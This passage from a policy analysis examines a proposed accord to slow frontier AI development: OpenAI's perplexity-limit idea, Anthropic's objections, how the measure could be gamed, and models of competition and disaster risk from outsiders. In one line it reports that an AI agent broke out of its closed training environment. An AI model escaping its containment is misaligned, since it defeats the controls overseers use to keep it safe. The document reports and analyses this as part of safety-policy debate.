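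OpenAI argues that without shared rules, careful developers fall behind. According to Constantin, the company says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of its closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gave no figure for that cost in the post.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It is e (2.718) raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would be a minimum that developers agree not to go below. OpenAI has published its own record of this measure, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors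 a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, when the model has only learned to predict text. It leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

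A limit on perplexity alone would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Such a limit would also cost them less than a limit on overall capability, because they could keep improving their products through reinforcement learning.

A company could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided an independent body judges compliance.

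### Rivals outside the agreement

The Accord leaves out the Chinese companies behind much of the recent growth in open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. It also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to many companies' models. Meta and Nvidia signed and have released open-weight models, but a company that downloads one can run it without the original developer's safeguards.

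Altman and Brockman address their proposal to "every frontier lab", which leaves out developers that are still behind the frontier. A developer some months behind could keep improving until it reached the limit, and if it refused to join, nothing in the proposal would stop it from going further. Kaplan's reply adds Anthropic's data to OpenAI's, but the exchange still includes no figures from Google, Meta or any maker of open-weight models.

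The logit model gives a rough idea of how much these gaps matter. Suppose two developers each have 40% of sales, outsiders have the other 20%, and customers' sensitivity to quality, b, is 0.05 per point. If one developer accepts a three-point loss alone, it loses 8.9% of its sales. If both accept it, each loses 3.1%. For small changes, the loss is about

b × points lost × share of sales held by firms that don't accept the cost.

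Open-weight models received 14% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August 2026. If every developer except the makers of these models joined an agreement, a three-point loss of quality would cost the members about 2% of their sales. An agreement among the closed developers would therefore avoid most of the loss of sales to competitors that a fixed drop in quality would otherwise cause. Apple's tracking prompt caused a similar shared loss for Meta and Snap, with Google and Amazon in the position of the open-weight makers.

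A limit on capability gives its members less protection, because outsiders keep improving their models while members wait. If open-weight models are still about 13 weeks behind, as they were in early 2025, a limit that stopped the leaders for three months could remove their whole lead. Members could also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. Larsen and colleagues warn that outsiders could get those methods through theft or leaks.

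The race model shows how one team outside a safety agreement can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams agree on a safety level of 0.9 and a third stays outside and chooses 0.3, with μ = 1. The outsider wins unless its capability is more than 0.6 below that of the better of the other two. If all three draw their capabilities from the same range, the outsider wins 86% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 62%, compared with 10% if all three had chosen 0.9. The example is too pessimistic if outsiders are well behind, as the makers of open-weight models have been. This suggests that a limit is safest while the leaders have a long lead, and that they need to use the extra time it gives them before that lead runs out.

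A law could bind developers that would never accept limits voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI research done by AI. A US law of this kind would cover American companies that haven't signed the Accord, but it couldn't directly control how a Chinese company trains its models. To protect American developers from Chinese competitors, Congress would also have to restrict which models American developers' customers may use. The ban that the two House committee chairs called for, on Chinese open-weight models in federal contract work, would affect only a small part of the market.
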